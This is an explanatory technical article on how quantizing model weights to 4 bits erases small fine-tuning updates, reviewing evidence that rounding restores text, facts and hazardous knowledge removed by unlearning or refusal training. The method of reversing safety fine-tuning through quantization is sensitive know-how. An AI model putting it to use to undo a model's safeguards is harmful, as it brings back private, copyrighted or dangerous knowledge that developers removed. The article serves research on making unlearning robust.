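# When Quantization Erases Small Fine-Tuning Updates

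## What happens to a small weight change when a model is rounded to fewer bits?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token, or small piece of text, at a time. It stores what it has learned in its weights, billions of numbers that scale the signals passing through the network. Developers first set the weights by training the model on a very large amount of text. Most then adjust them by fine-tuning, a much shorter round of training on a smaller dataset. Fine-tuning might teach the model to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests or stop reciting a copyrighted novel. It usually changes each weight only slightly. The update, δ, is a weight's value after fine-tuning minus its value before.

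Quantization, which is applied after fine-tuning, stores the weights with fewer bits by rounding each one to a member of a small set of allowed values, so the model takes fewer resources to run. If the gap between allowed values is much wider than the fine-tuning update, the old and new weights will often round to the same value, which erases the update to that weight. The problem drew attention after Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that quantizing a model can restore text that fine-tuning had removed.

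People quantize models mostly to save memory. Most language models come in bf16, a 16-bit number format that keeps about three significant decimal digits and takes two bytes per weight. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) gives the example of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model with 70 billion weights. In bf16, the weights fill 140 GB and need at least two 80 GB graphics processors (GPUs), while in 4 bits they fill 35 GB and fit on one. Quantized models also run faster. The hardware has to fetch the weights from memory to produce each token, and according to *1-Bit Wonder* (2026), this traffic usually limits speed more than the arithmetic does, unless the machine is serving many requests at once. Quantization does not require retraining. In *GPTQ*, Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) quantized models of about 175 billion weights in roughly four hours on a single GPU.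 Anyone who has the weights can therefore do it, including people who had no part in the fine-tuning or in the tests that followed it.

### Rounding to the nearest allowed value

The simplest method is round-to-nearest. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, define it for a group of weights as

Q(w) = Δ · Round(w / Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

Here N is the number of bits, max|w| is the largest absolute weight in the group, and Δ is the quantization step, the gap between neighbouring allowed values. The quantized file stores the whole number Round(w/Δ) for each weight and one copy of the scale Δ for the whole group, and software multiplies the two when the model runs. Every weight between (i − ½)Δ and (i + ½)Δ rounds to the whole number i. That range is called a cell, and the one from −Δ/2 to Δ/2 is the zero cell.

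The largest weight in a group sets the step for the whole group because the allowed values must extend far enough to include it. Four bits give only sixteen values. If one weight is ten times larger than its neighbours, most of those values cover a nearly empty range, and the neighbours are rounded to the few values around zero. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) describes this outlier problem and the common solution, which is to divide the weights into small blocks, each with its own scale. QLoRA uses blocks of 64, while Lin and colleagues use 128. Smaller blocks limit the damage from an outlier but need more scales. One 32-bit scale for every 64 weights adds half a bit per weight.

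Take a group whose largest weight is 0.064. At 4 bits the step is 0.064/8 = 0.008. At 8 bits it is 0.064/128 = 0.0005, sixteen times finer. Suppose fine-tuning raises some other weights in the group by δ = 0.0001 each. What happens to them depends on where they started:

| Weight before → after fine-tuning | Stored at 4 bits, before → after | Stored at 8 bits, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0100 → 0.0101 | 0.008 → 0.008 | 0.0100 → 0.0100 |
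| 0.0102 → 0.0103 | 0.008 → 0.008 | 0.0100 → 0.0105 |
| 0.01195 → 0.01205 | 0.008 → 0.016 | 0.0120 → 0.0120 |

The weight at 0.0100 loses its update at both precisions. The update is erased because the quantized tuned weight equals the quantized original. The weight at 0.01195 is just below 0.012, the boundary between two 4-bit cells. The same small update moves it across that boundary, so its stored value jumps by a full step of 0.008, eighty times the change that fine-tuning made. 8-bit rounding erases the update to this weight because both values lie well inside one 8-bit cell. Finer steps make an update more likely to survive rounding, but they don't guarantee that it will for a particular weight.

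If weights are spread evenly across their cells, a change of 0.0001 moves 1 in 80 of them across a boundary at 4 bits and 1 in 5 at 8 bits. An update survives quantization only if it moves the weight into a different cell, as Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) state in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*. Zhang and colleagues write that the change must exceed the step, but this is too strict, because the third weight in the table changes cells after a smaller update. *QUAIL* (2026), another paper on unlearning, also treats the erasure of an update smaller than half a step as a matter of probability.

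The numbers in the example are close to real ones. *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* (Yuan and Yuan, 2026) reports typical (root mean square) updates between about 0.00009 and 0.00016 in three variants of a fine-tuning run on Llama-2-7B. In the 4-bit model, the median zero cell was roughly 0.006 to 0.010 wide, depending on the group size.

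A change to the largest weight in a group can alter how the other weights round. If it goes from 0.0640 to 0.0641, the 4-bit step grows from 0.008 to 0.0080125, and every rounding boundary in the group moves slightly away from zero. A weight of 0.01201 that fine-tuning left unchanged would then round to about 0.008 instead of 0.016. Implementations also differ in how they handle the largest weight. Four bits hold the whole numbers from −8 to 7, so a weight of exactly +0.064, which would need code 8, is stored as 7. Some quantizers avoid this by using only −7 to 7 and dividing the largest weight by 7, which gives a step of about 0.0091, but the example here divides by 8.

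### Number formats

The example uses INT4 and INT8, which store weights as 4-bit and 8-bit whole numbers with evenly spaced allowed values. In other formats the values are spaced unevenly, so the step between them depends on where in the range a weight lies.

Dettmers and colleagues designed NF4 for trained weights, which roughly follow a bell curve around zero. They placed its sixteen values so that about the same number of weights should round to each one, which makes the values close together near zero and farther apart at the ends. If the largest weight is 0.064, the values next to zero are about −0.0058 and 0.0051, and the top two values are about 0.018 apart.

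FP4 is a 4-bit floating-point number: one bit for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the fraction. Its nonzero magnitudes range only from 0.5 to 6, as *Training LLMs with MXFP4* (2025) points out, so it is of little use without a shared scale. In bitsandbytes, a widely used quantization library, FP4 refers to a different set of values. According to Yuan and Yuan, the smallest nonzero values in that version are ±1/192 of the group's largest weight, followed by a wide gap. In the example, any weight between −0.0055 and 0.0055 becomes either zero or ±0.00033, and the next larger magnitude is about 0.0107.

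MXFP4 adds a scale to ordinary FP4. *Microscaling Data Formats for Deep Learning* (Rouhani, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes the format as blocks of 32 FP4 numbers that share one scale, which must be a power of two. To find the scale, the conversion takes the largest weight in the block, rounds it down to a power of two and divides by four. If the largest weight is 0.064, it rounds down to 1/16 and the scale is 1/64, or 0.0156. The allowed values are then 0.0078 apart near zero and 0.031 apart at the top of the range. A slight change to the largest weight normally doesn't change the scale, because the weight still rounds down to the same power of two. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models with most of their weights already in MXFP4. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the size as 4.25 bits per weight, which is four bits plus 1/32 of an 8-bit scale.

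FP8 is 8-bit floating point. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (2022) defines two versions and recommends E4M3, which has four exponent bits and three fraction bits, for weights. Over most of E4M3's range, neighbouring values differ by 6 to 12 percent, so small weights get finer steps than large ones.

### Rounding with the help of sample data

Round-to-nearest rounds each weight separately, regardless of what the weight does in the network. Two popular methods, GPTQ and AWQ, first run a small set of sample texts, called calibration data, through the model. They then use the results to limit the error that rounding causes in each layer's output.

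GPTQ rounds a layer's weight matrix one column at a time. After rounding a column, it calculates the resulting error in the layer's output on the sample texts, then adjusts the remaining columns to offset that error. The allowed values stay fixed, but a weight may have moved some way from its original value before it is rounded. As a result, when two models differ by a small δ, corresponding weights can round to the same value, or to different values, where the simple cell rule would predict otherwise.

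AWQ keeps round-to-nearest but rescales the weights first. Lin and colleagues found that a small share of weights, those that multiply the typically largest inputs, matters far more than the rest. AWQ multiplies these weights by a factor s greater than one, rounds them, and divides by s again when the model runs. As long as the group's largest weight stays the same, their effective step shrinks to Δ/s. In the running example, s = 2 would give them a step of 0.004 and double the chance that an update of 0.0001 crosses a boundary. AWQ searches for the scaling that keeps the layer's output on the sample texts closest to the original.

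### Adapters: LoRA and QLoRA

Low-rank adaptation, described in *LoRA* (2021), fine-tunes a model without changing its original weights. It trains only small added matrices. For a weight matrix W, the tuned layer uses W + BA, usually with BA multiplied by a scaling factor. B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide, so their product has the same shape as W, but together they contain far fewer numbers to train. On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, this cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000.

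The effect of rounding on a LoRA update depends on how the adapter is used. If B and A are kept as separate 16-bit matrices beside a quantized W, rounding W does not change the update. The adapter can also be merged by adding the scaled product BA to W before quantizing the result. Each entry of the scaled product is then the δ for one weight and is subject to the same cell boundaries as any other update.

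QLoRA also stores the frozen base in 4 bits during training, usually in NF4. The software converts the base weights back to bf16 whenever it needs them. Training changes only the adapters, which remain in 16 bits. This let Dettmers and colleagues fine-tune a model with 65 billion weights on a single 48 GB GPU, whereas ordinary 16-bit fine-tuning would have needed more than 780 GB of memory.

### Unlearning and its small updates

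Unlearning is fine-tuning meant to remove chosen knowledge, such as private data or copyrighted text, while keeping the rest. It starts from a division of the training data into a forget set and a retain set. The ideal result would behave like a model trained on the retain set alone. Retraining from scratch would produce such a model but costs far too much, so unlearning methods approximate it by minimizing a sum of two terms:

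average forget loss + α · average retain loss

The first term penalizes the model for remembering the forget set, the second penalizes it for losing ability on the retain set, and α sets the balance.

Gradient ascent (GA) is the older of the two usual forget losses. Ordinary training raises the probability that the model gives to each next token of a text, and gradient ascent lowers it by reversing the sign of the loss. This loss has no built-in stopping point, so the probability can keep falling long after the model has effectively forgotten the text, and the model's general abilities can collapse too.

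Negative preference optimization (NPO) puts a brake on this. It compares the probability p that the current model gives to a forget-set text with the probability p₀ that the original model gave, and minimizes

−(2/β) · log σ(−β · log(p/p₀))

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant that Zhang and colleagues set to 0.1. At the start p equals p₀, and the loss pushes exactly as hard as gradient ascent. The push weakens as p falls. By the time the logarithm of p has dropped by 30, which for a passage of a hundred tokens is only 0.3 per token, it is down to about a tenth of its initial strength.

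Neither loss protects the rest of the model's knowledge, so researchers usually add one of two retain terms. Gradient descent on the retain set (GDR) continues ordinary training on the text to be kept. KLR penalizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the tuned model's predictions on retain-set text have drifted from the original model's. Papers label the combinations GA+GDR, NPO+KLR and so on.

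KLR keeps the model's outputs close to where they started, and low learning rates keep the weights close to their starting values. Zhang and colleagues list the peak learning rates used with MUSE and TOFU, two standard unlearning benchmarks, and none exceeds 0.00001. Meta trained Llama 3 8B with a peak of 0.0003. With AdamW, the usual training algorithm, one step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate times a factor, which Yuan and Yuan recorded at no more than 1.29. At a learning rate of 0.00001 and a factor of one, a weight needs ten steps in the same direction to move 0.0001, the change in the running example. It would need four hundred such steps to move from the middle of a 4-bit cell to its edge.

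## Does quantizing an unlearned model bring the removed knowledge back?

Quantizing an unlearned model to 4 bits often brings the removed knowledge back. Zhang and colleagues took models that had largely stopped reproducing a set of news articles or the Harry Potter novels and rounded their weights to 4 bits. With three of the six unlearning methods in their main experiments, the rounded model reproduced the text nearly as well as a quantized model that had never gone through unlearning. Almost nothing came back at 8 bits. They posted the result in October 2024 and presented it the next year at ICLR, a machine learning conference. Other groups have since repeated the test, and some newer unlearning methods showed little or no recovery after 4-bit rounding.

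### The MUSE benchmark

The main experiments use MUSE, which has two collections of text, News and Books. News contains BBC articles published after August 2023, split into a forget set, a retain set and a holdout set that no model trains on. In Books, the forget set is the Harry Potter novels and the retain set is material from a fan wiki about them.

MUSE also comes with two models for each collection. Both start from a base model that had not seen the text in pretraining, which is Llama-2-7B for News and ICLM-7B for Books. The original model, which needs unlearning, was fine-tuned on the forget and retain sets together. The retrained model was fine-tuned on the retain set alone and is what perfect unlearning would produce.

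Zhang and colleagues applied six methods to the original models: gradient ascent (GA) and negative preference optimization (NPO), each alone or with one of two retain terms, GDR or KLR. They used a learning rate of 0.00001 throughout and made ten passes over the data for News and five for Books. They then quantized each model to 8 bits and to 4 bits with round-to-nearest and scored every version on four measures.

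The first measure is verbatim recall. The model continues a forget-set passage from its opening, and the score is the overlap between its continuation and the real one. MUSE computes the overlap with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. A score of 100 is a perfect match. The second and third measures use the same overlap score on answers to questions about the forget set and the retain set, respectively. Good unlearning lowers the score on forget-set questions and leaves the score on retain-set questions unchanged.

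The fourth measure, privacy leakage, assesses whether an outsider could tell that the forget set was in the training data. Models usually assign higher probability to text they have trained on, so an attacker can compare the probabilities of the forget set and the holdout articles. MUSE reports how far the attack's success on the unlearned model differs from its success on the retrained model. A score of zero is ideal. A strongly negative score means that the forget set still looks like training data, and a strongly positive one means that unlearning has made it less probable than text the model has never seen, which also reveals that the model was trained on it.

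### Verbatim recall at 8 and 4 bits

The verbatim recall scores are below. "Full" means the model before quantization.

| Model | News, full | News, 8-bit | News, 4-bit | Books, full | Books, 8-bit | Books, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 40.8 | 34.2 | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | – | 18.5 | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| GA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GA+GDR | 0.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
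| GA+KLR | 14.1 | 15.3 | 33.8 | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| NPO+GDR | 0.3 | 0.1 | 33.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO+KLR | 16.6 | 17.0 | 34.1 | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

With NPO+GDR on News, unlearning cut verbatim recall from 58.4 to 0.3. Quantizing the unlearned model to 8 bits left recall at 0.1, but quantizing it to 4 bits raised recall to 33.2. The original model's recall drops to 34.2 at 4 bits, so at that precision the unlearned model recalls almost as much as the original.

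The other three measures show the same pattern. At 4 bits, the NPO+GDR model scores 51.4 on forget-set questions, against 54.4 for the quantized original. Quantizing changes its privacy leakage from 107.2 to −99.8 and raises its retain-set score from 38.6 to 48.2, and both new values exactly match those of the quantized original. Rounding to 4 bits normally makes a model worse at answering questions, but here it also reversed the collateral damage from unlearning, so a developer who checked only general usefulness after quantizing would see an improvement.

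Rounding does not raise these scores by itself, because the retrained models' verbatim recall falls slightly at 4 bits, from 20.8 to 18.5 on News and from 14.3 to 13.6 on Books.

The baseline on News is about 20, not zero, because a retrained model that has never seen the articles can still guess some of a continuation. At 4 bits, the gap between the retrained and original models is only 15.7 points on News but 71.7 on Books, so Books is a much better test. NPO+GDR closes 73 percent of the Books gap, NPO+KLR 80 percent and GA+KLR 86 percent.

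GA+GDR closes only 6 percent of the gap. Its verbatim recall on Books reaches 17.9, slightly above the retrained model's 13.6. But quantization raises its score on forget-set questions from 2.9 to 33.7, close to the quantized original's 36.8 and well above the retrained model's 24.1. This suggests that quantization restored the facts of the novels without most of their wording.

Plain gradient ascent scores zero in every column, including on the retain set at every precision, because without a retain term it has ruined the model. Its zeros therefore don't show that the unlearning survives quantization. NPO without a retain term leaves the full-precision model just as broken, but on News, rounding to 4 bits partly repairs it, returning verbatim recall to 16.2 and the retain-set score to 27.9.

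In full precision, the NPO+GDR News model had stopped reciting the articles but still scored 46.1 on questions about them, compared with 33.1 for the retrained model. Much of the knowledge had never been removed, so the rise in the recitation score from 0.3 to 33.2 after quantization overstates how much there was to recover.

### The 21 and 83 percent figures

In the paper's most quoted result, Zhang and colleagues report that models unlearned using methods with a retain term keep an average of 21 percent of the targeted knowledge in full precision and 83 percent after 4-bit quantization.

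The paper gives no formula for the average and only one worked example, in which GA+KLR on Books goes from 13 percent before quantization to about 89 percent after. This fits dividing verbatim recall by the original model's score at the same precision, since 13.0/99.8 is 13 percent and 75.6/85.3 is 89 percent. Applying the same division to all four methods and both collections gives averages of about 10 percent before quantization and 80 percent after. If the forget-set questions count equally, the averages become 23 and 86 percent. Neither pair matches the published one exactly, but both show a similar rise.

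The denominator matters more than the missing formula. The 83 percent is relative to the *quantized* original, so it doesn't mean that a 4-bit model recites 83 percent as much as the model did before unlearning. NPO+GDR on News, for example, reaches 97 percent this way, but 57 percent relative to the unquantized original. The right floor is also above zero, because the retrained News model, which never saw the articles, would "retain" 54 percent at 4 bits.

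The Books results are also inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues list the ordinary methods again later in the paper to compare them with their own remedy, and three of the full-precision models have different verbatim recall scores there: 23.8 instead of 13.0 for GA+KLR, 22.6 instead of 12.4 for NPO+KLR, and 3.2 instead of 0.4 for NPO+GDR. The 4-bit scores are identical in both places. Zhang and colleagues say both sets of runs used the same settings and do not explain the difference. Perhaps one set of full-precision scores came from other checkpoints. The higher starting scores would make the recovery smaller, but a rise from 23.8 to 75.6 is still large.

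### Other quantizers, other targets

GPTQ and AWQ choose their rounding with the help of sample text, so they might have preserved more of the unlearning. On News they didn't. These are the 4-bit verbatim recall scores:

| Method | Round-to-nearest | AWQ | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA+GDR | 25.0 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| GA+KLR | 33.8 | 33.7 | 33.2 |
| NPO | 16.2 | 15.8 | 15.9 |
| NPO+GDR | 33.2 | 29.4 | 30.1 |
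| NPO+KLR | 34.1 | 31.6 | 32.8 |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the sample text is too general to help. It typically comes from sources such as Wikipedia, so it doesn't help the quantizer preserve behaviour on the forget set. They ran this comparison only on News, where a model that has seen the articles differs little from one that hasn't, so a test on Books would have been more informative.

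A second test used RWKU, a benchmark whose targets are 200 famous people. The model learned about these people in pretraining rather than in a fine-tuning run set up for the experiment. RWKU measures the remaining knowledge with fill-in-the-blank items, direct questions and adversarial prompts written to draw the information out. Gradient ascent had reduced the score on direct questions from 76.4 to 27.6, and 4-bit rounding raised it to 49.3. After NPO, rounding raised the score less, from 36.1 to 42.7.

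The third method tested on RWKU trains the model to reply that it does not know the answer when asked about a target. After 4-bit rounding, the model's score rose from 25.7 to 47.3 on direct questions and from 34.2 to 66.9 on adversarial prompts, compared with 77.7 before unlearning. Its score on fill-in-the-blank items, which the refusal training had hardly affected, fell from 76.6 to 66.6. The paper attributes this fall to general damage from rounding.

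Finally, they tested two methods on Books that target the model's internal activations instead of its output probabilities. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) pushes the activations that forget-set text produces toward a random direction. The second method adds latent adversarial training to RMU, which trains the model while deliberately disturbing those activations. Quantizing to 4 bits raised verbatim recall from 14.2 to 50.5 with RMU and from 11.7 to 43.0 with the combination. But it also raised both models' retain-set scores from zero to around 40. As with plain NPO, the models were already broken before quantization, so we can learn little from these results about how quantization affects RMU when it works properly.

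### The authors' explanation

Zhang and colleagues attribute the results to how small the updates are. Unlearning changes the weights so little that at 4 bits most of them round to the same values as before. The quantized unlearned model is therefore nearly identical to the quantized original, which still has most of the knowledge. At 8 bits, enough of the update survives rounding for the unlearning to remain effective.

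Most of their evidence for this is indirect. The unlearned model's scores return to those of the quantized original, the effect appears at 4 bits but not at 8, and training with a learning rate ten times higher largely prevented it. But models with different weights can have the same scores. Unlearning might be so fragile that any change to the weights about as large as quantization's would disrupt it, even one that left the update in place.

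*QUAIL* compares the weights of a Llama-2-7B model before and after GA+GDR unlearning on News. The average change was 0.00003, and 83 percent of the weights did not change at all, which suggests that the number format used in training had already rounded away some of the update. After 4-bit rounding, more than 99.9 percent of the stored values were the same in both models. However, the quantizer was unusually coarse, with a step of about 0.27, because it used one scale for a whole matrix or for the whole model. With a step of 0.008, more typical of quantizers that scale each small group of weights separately, the same average change would still alter only about 0.4 percent of the stored values if the weights are spread evenly within the rounding intervals.

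The explanation is probably right as far as it goes, but a low learning rate can't be the whole reason that an update disappears. In the same experiments, the original Books model learned to recite Harry Potter through fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.00001, for five passes over the data. Zhang and colleagues used the same rate and number of passes to make it forget. Rounding the original model to 4 bits lowered its verbatim recall only from 99.8 to 85.3, so most of what it had learned survived, whereas rounding reversed most of the unlearning. The two runs also differ in other ways, including the data and the retain term, which pulls the weights back toward where they started.

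### Later tests on MUSE

Two groups working on remedies first reran the standard unlearning methods. Abitante and colleagues repeated all six on Llama-2-7B and again found that unlearning failed at 4 bits but held at 8 bits. *QUAIL* reports that 4-bit quantization raised verbatim recall from 0.0 to 24.36 for GA+GDR on News, close to the 25.0 that Zhang and colleagues found.

Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026) make a more varied comparison in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*. Their method, MASC, lowers the model's preference for each word of a forget-set passage only until a few likely alternatives can compete. Training stops once that is true for a large enough share of the words. They quantized models unlearned with MASC and six other methods to 4 bits. Each cell below gives the full-precision score, then the 4-bit score.

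| Model | News, verbatim | News, questions | Books, verbatim | Books, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.25 → 46.40 | 66.45 → 54.32 | 99.70 → 94.02 | 47.12 → 38.13 |
| Retrained | 20.26 → 20.06 | 32.55 → 35.35 | 14.45 → 14.00 | 30.29 → 24.41 |
| GA | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| GA+GDR | 0.26 → 7.36 | 25.30 → 47.28 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 29.04 |
| NPO | 0.00 → 14.61 | 0.00 → 29.41 | 0.00 → 4.70 | 0.00 → 3.53 |
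| NPO+KLR | 6.32 → 39.35 | 51.78 → 52.19 | 0.00 → 49.17 | 23.34 → 35.96 |
| SimNPO | 8.03 → 37.58 | 45.81 → 48.82 | 0.00 → 71.27 | 0.00 → 33.99 |
| RMU | 27.15 → 21.77 | 47.81 → 36.80 | 11.05 → 8.37 | 22.37 → 11.16 |
| MASC | 1.10 → 5.79 | 19.37 → 28.80 | 0.90 → 0.87 | 30.90 → 25.48 |

SimNPO, a variant of NPO that doesn't use the original model as a reference and adjusts for text length, shows the largest recovery. On Books, its verbatim recall rises from zero to 71.27 after quantization. NPO+KLR also recovers strongly, though it closes only 44 percent of the gap between the quantized retrained and original models, compared with 80 percent in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. On Books, GA+GDR again recovers the answers but not the exact wording.

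RMU shows no recovery here, and this time its models worked, with retain-set scores of 41.95 on News and 60.76 on Books. The News result is only a weak success because RMU had barely unlearned the articles before quantization, and its full-precision verbatim recall was higher than the retrained model's. On Books, RMU had forgotten more than the retrained model and stayed that way after quantization, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found for their broken RMU model.

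MASC resists quantization well. On News, some of the removed knowledge returns, but both scores stay below those of the quantized retrained model, and on Books none returns. This resistance came with a loss of retained knowledge on News, where MASC's full-precision retain-set score was 23.14, less than half of the original model's 54.90. On Books it kept 65.30 out of 69.13. The reason for its resistance is less clear. Di Gennaro and colleagues trained MASC through LoRA adapters at a learning rate of 0.0001, ten times the usual rate for unlearning, which should produce larger updates. They do not state whether they merged the adapter into the weights before rounding. If they kept it separate in 16 bits, quantization did not change the update, and the test would provide little evidence about MASC itself.

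They don't name their quantizer either, and the choice evidently matters. Their 4-bit original scores 46.40 on News, while the one Zhang and colleagues used scores 34.2. Abitante and colleagues got 46.35 with round-to-nearest, so two implementations of that method can differ by twelve points on nominally the same model. Scores from different papers are comparable only relative to each paper's own quantized original.

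Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KUDA*, also report a method that resists quantization. KUDA changes one weight matrix in each of a few chosen layers. It moves the model's internal representation of the forget set away from its original position and removes the parts of each update that would most disturb the retain set. On Books, verbatim recall was 0.05 in full precision, 0.08 at 8 bits and 1.56 at 4 bits. On News, it was 8.71, 9.28 and 7.90. Scores on forget-set questions did not rise at 4 bits on Books and stayed below 1 on News.

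Fang and colleagues extended the test to WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so random guessing should get 25 percent right.

| Model | Before unlearning | KUDA, full | KUDA, 8-bit | KUDA, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-Beta | 51.59 | 28.03 | 27.73 | 27.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.80 | 26.28 | 26.59 | 25.16 |
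| Qwen3-8B | 56.47 | 27.05 | 27.14 | 25.60 |

None of the three models shows any recovery of the removed knowledge. The 4-bit versions lost some general ability, though. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 60.64 to 52.94, so rounding may account for a small part of its low score on hazardous questions.

Fang and colleagues quantized only the models that KUDA had produced, not the original models or those unlearned with the older methods, so they have no example of knowledge coming back under their setup for comparison. This is a minor gap on MUSE, where others have often seen recovery, but a serious one on WMDP, because the same test might have shown no recovery for any method.

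### Tests on TOFU

The other standard benchmark, TOFU, consists of questions and answers about 200 invented authors, so a model can have learned about them only from the benchmark. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the authors and then remove what it learned about some of them, most often 10 percent. TOFU measures how much the model's answers overlap with the true ones, the probability the model gives to the true answer, and whether it still gives that answer a higher probability than altered, false versions. A combined utility score covers the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts.

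Di Gennaro et al. and Fang et al. both used TOFU, but neither group reports 4-bit results on it. The available evidence comes from small, informal experiments by individuals, and their results conflict.

One of them measured the average probability that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct assigned to the true answer. This was 0.992 before unlearning and 0.104 in a model trained without the forgotten authors. GA+GDR lowered it to 0.028. Rounding to 8 bits left it at 0.033, but rounding to 4 bits in the NF4 format raised it to 0.672. The 4-bit rounding also raised RMU from 0.067 to 0.649, but SimNPO only from 0.088 to 0.210. SimNPO's weight changes were about twice as large as those of GA+GDR, which fits the idea that bigger updates survive better. SimNPO's collapse on MUSE Books is harder to reconcile with that idea, and evidently the choice of method alone doesn't determine the outcome. The same experiment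 also showed that other forms of compression can undo unlearning. Setting the smallest 20 percent of the weights to zero, without any rounding, raised the GA+GDR model's probability to 0.979.

The second experiment used a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and found far less recovery. After NPO, 4-bit rounding raised the probability of the true answer from 0.209 to 0.353, about a fifth of the way back to the 0.881 measured before unlearning. With SimNPO, and with a method that trains the model to say it doesn't know, recovery was 3 percent or less. Even the quantized NPO model did not produce the forgotten names, book titles or awards when asked 20 of the questions directly. A rise in the true answer's probability can reveal some recovery even when the answer is still too unlikely for the model to give.

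## What size of update survives rounding?

Papers on this problem often assume that rounding erases any update smaller than the quantization step. *DAQ* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weight that fine-tuning moves from 5.0 to 5.3, where the allowed values are whole numbers. The tuned weight rounds back to 5, "completely erasing the fine-tuning information". Rounding up to 6 would preserve some sign of the update, but the squared error would be 0.49 instead of 0.09, so a quantizer that minimizes squared error rounds to 5.

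The update in the example disappears because the weight starts at 5.0, as far as possible from a rounding boundary. A weight that starts at 5.3 ends at 5.6 and rounds to 6, so the same update of 0.3 raises its stored value by 1. If the starting points are spread evenly between 4.5 and 5.5, three in ten weights gain 1 and the rest gain nothing, so the average gain is 0.3, the same as the update. Weights all start on allowed values only if the base model has already been quantized, like the FP8 release of DeepSeek-V3 that Yu and colleagues tested their method on.

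### From one weight to a million

Consider one weight at a random place in a cell of width Δ, and an update δ smaller than Δ. The weight changes cells if it starts within |δ| of the boundary it is moving towards. This strip makes up |δ|/Δ of the cell, so that is the chance of crossing. A weight that crosses jumps by Δ in the direction of the update, and a weight that doesn't cross keeps its old stored value. The average size of the change is therefore

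(|δ|/Δ) · Δ = |δ|

and since every jump goes the same way as the update, the average change is simply δ. Its variance is Δ|δ| − δ².

In the running example, where one weight in eighty crosses a rounding boundary at 4 bits, the standard deviation of the change is 0.00089, about nine times the update itself. The outcome for any single weight therefore depends mostly on chance.

The chance that an update changes the rounded weight rises linearly with the update's size, from zero for no update to certainty for an update of one full step. Across this range, the average change after rounding equals the update, so no update is too small to survive on average. Smaller updates are noisier relative to their size.

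The noise matters less when many weights contribute to the same result. Suppose fine-tuning moves d weights by |δ| each, some up and some down, and count a stored change as positive if it goes the way fine-tuning moved the weight. The changes add up to d|δ| on average. If the positions of the weights are independent and the update is much smaller than the step, the standard deviation of the total is about √(dΔ|δ|). Dividing the first by the second gives the signal-to-noise ratio:

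d|δ| / √(dΔ|δ|) = √(d|δ|/Δ)

The quantity under the last square root is the expected number of weights that cross a rounding boundary, about 12,500 out of a million. Fine-tuning moved the weights by a total of 100, and 12,500 jumps of 0.008 also total 100, give or take 0.9. The total is about 112 times that variation.

Despite this, the quantized update looks very little like the original. We can compare them by treating each as a vector of a million changes and taking the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Here the cosine is √(|δ|/Δ), or 0.11. Quantization replaces a million tiny changes with 12,500 large ones, so the quantized vector is about nine times as long as the original, and almost all of that length is noise.

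Yuan and Yuan use a different measure, the projection ratio ρ, which leaves out the perpendicular noise:

ρ = ⟨ΔQ, ΔW⟩ / ‖ΔW‖²

ΔW is the original update, and ΔQ is the difference between the quantized tuned model and the quantized original. The brackets denote the dot product, and ‖ΔW‖ is the length of the original update. If ρ is 1, the quantized update equals the original plus a component perpendicular to it. If ρ is 0, the quantized update has no component in the original direction.

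The same million weights compare as follows at the two precisions:

| Expected value | 4 bits | 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that change cells | 12,500 | 200,000 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 112 | 447 |
| Projection ratio | 1 | 1 |
| Cosine with the original update | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Noise length, relative to the original update | 8.9 | 2.0 |

In this model, going from 8 bits to 4 only adds noise and does not shrink the update. So either the noise caused the recovery that Zhang and colleagues found at 4 bits, or their updates violated the assumptions behind the calculation.

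A ratio of 112 and a cosine of 0.11 are compatible because the noise is spread over a million dimensions. Only about a thousandth of its length falls along any one direction, whereas all of the surviving signal lies along the update. The ratio of 112 is the best case because it applies to the direction of the update itself. Each behaviour has its own direction, in which a small change to the weights would alter that behaviour fastest. If this direction has a cosine of c with the update, the ratio falls to 112c, according to the general bound that Yuan and Yuan prove. At c = 0.01, noise and signal are about equal.

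The number of weights also matters. Each output of a layer depends on one row of its weight matrix. If that row holds 4,096 weights, about 51 would cross a rounding boundary, giving a ratio of about 7. The averaging becomes reliable only when later layers combine many such outputs.

### When the average holds

Yuan and Yuan trace this result to research on dithering, the practice of adding a small random offset to a signal before rounding it. They cite Schuchman's *Dither Signals and Their Effect on Quantization Noise* (1964) and Gray and Stockham's *Dithered Quantizers* (1993). Rounding alone always sends the same input to the same output, and details finer than the step disappear. Adding the offset makes the same input sometimes round up and sometimes down, in proportions that preserve those details on average.

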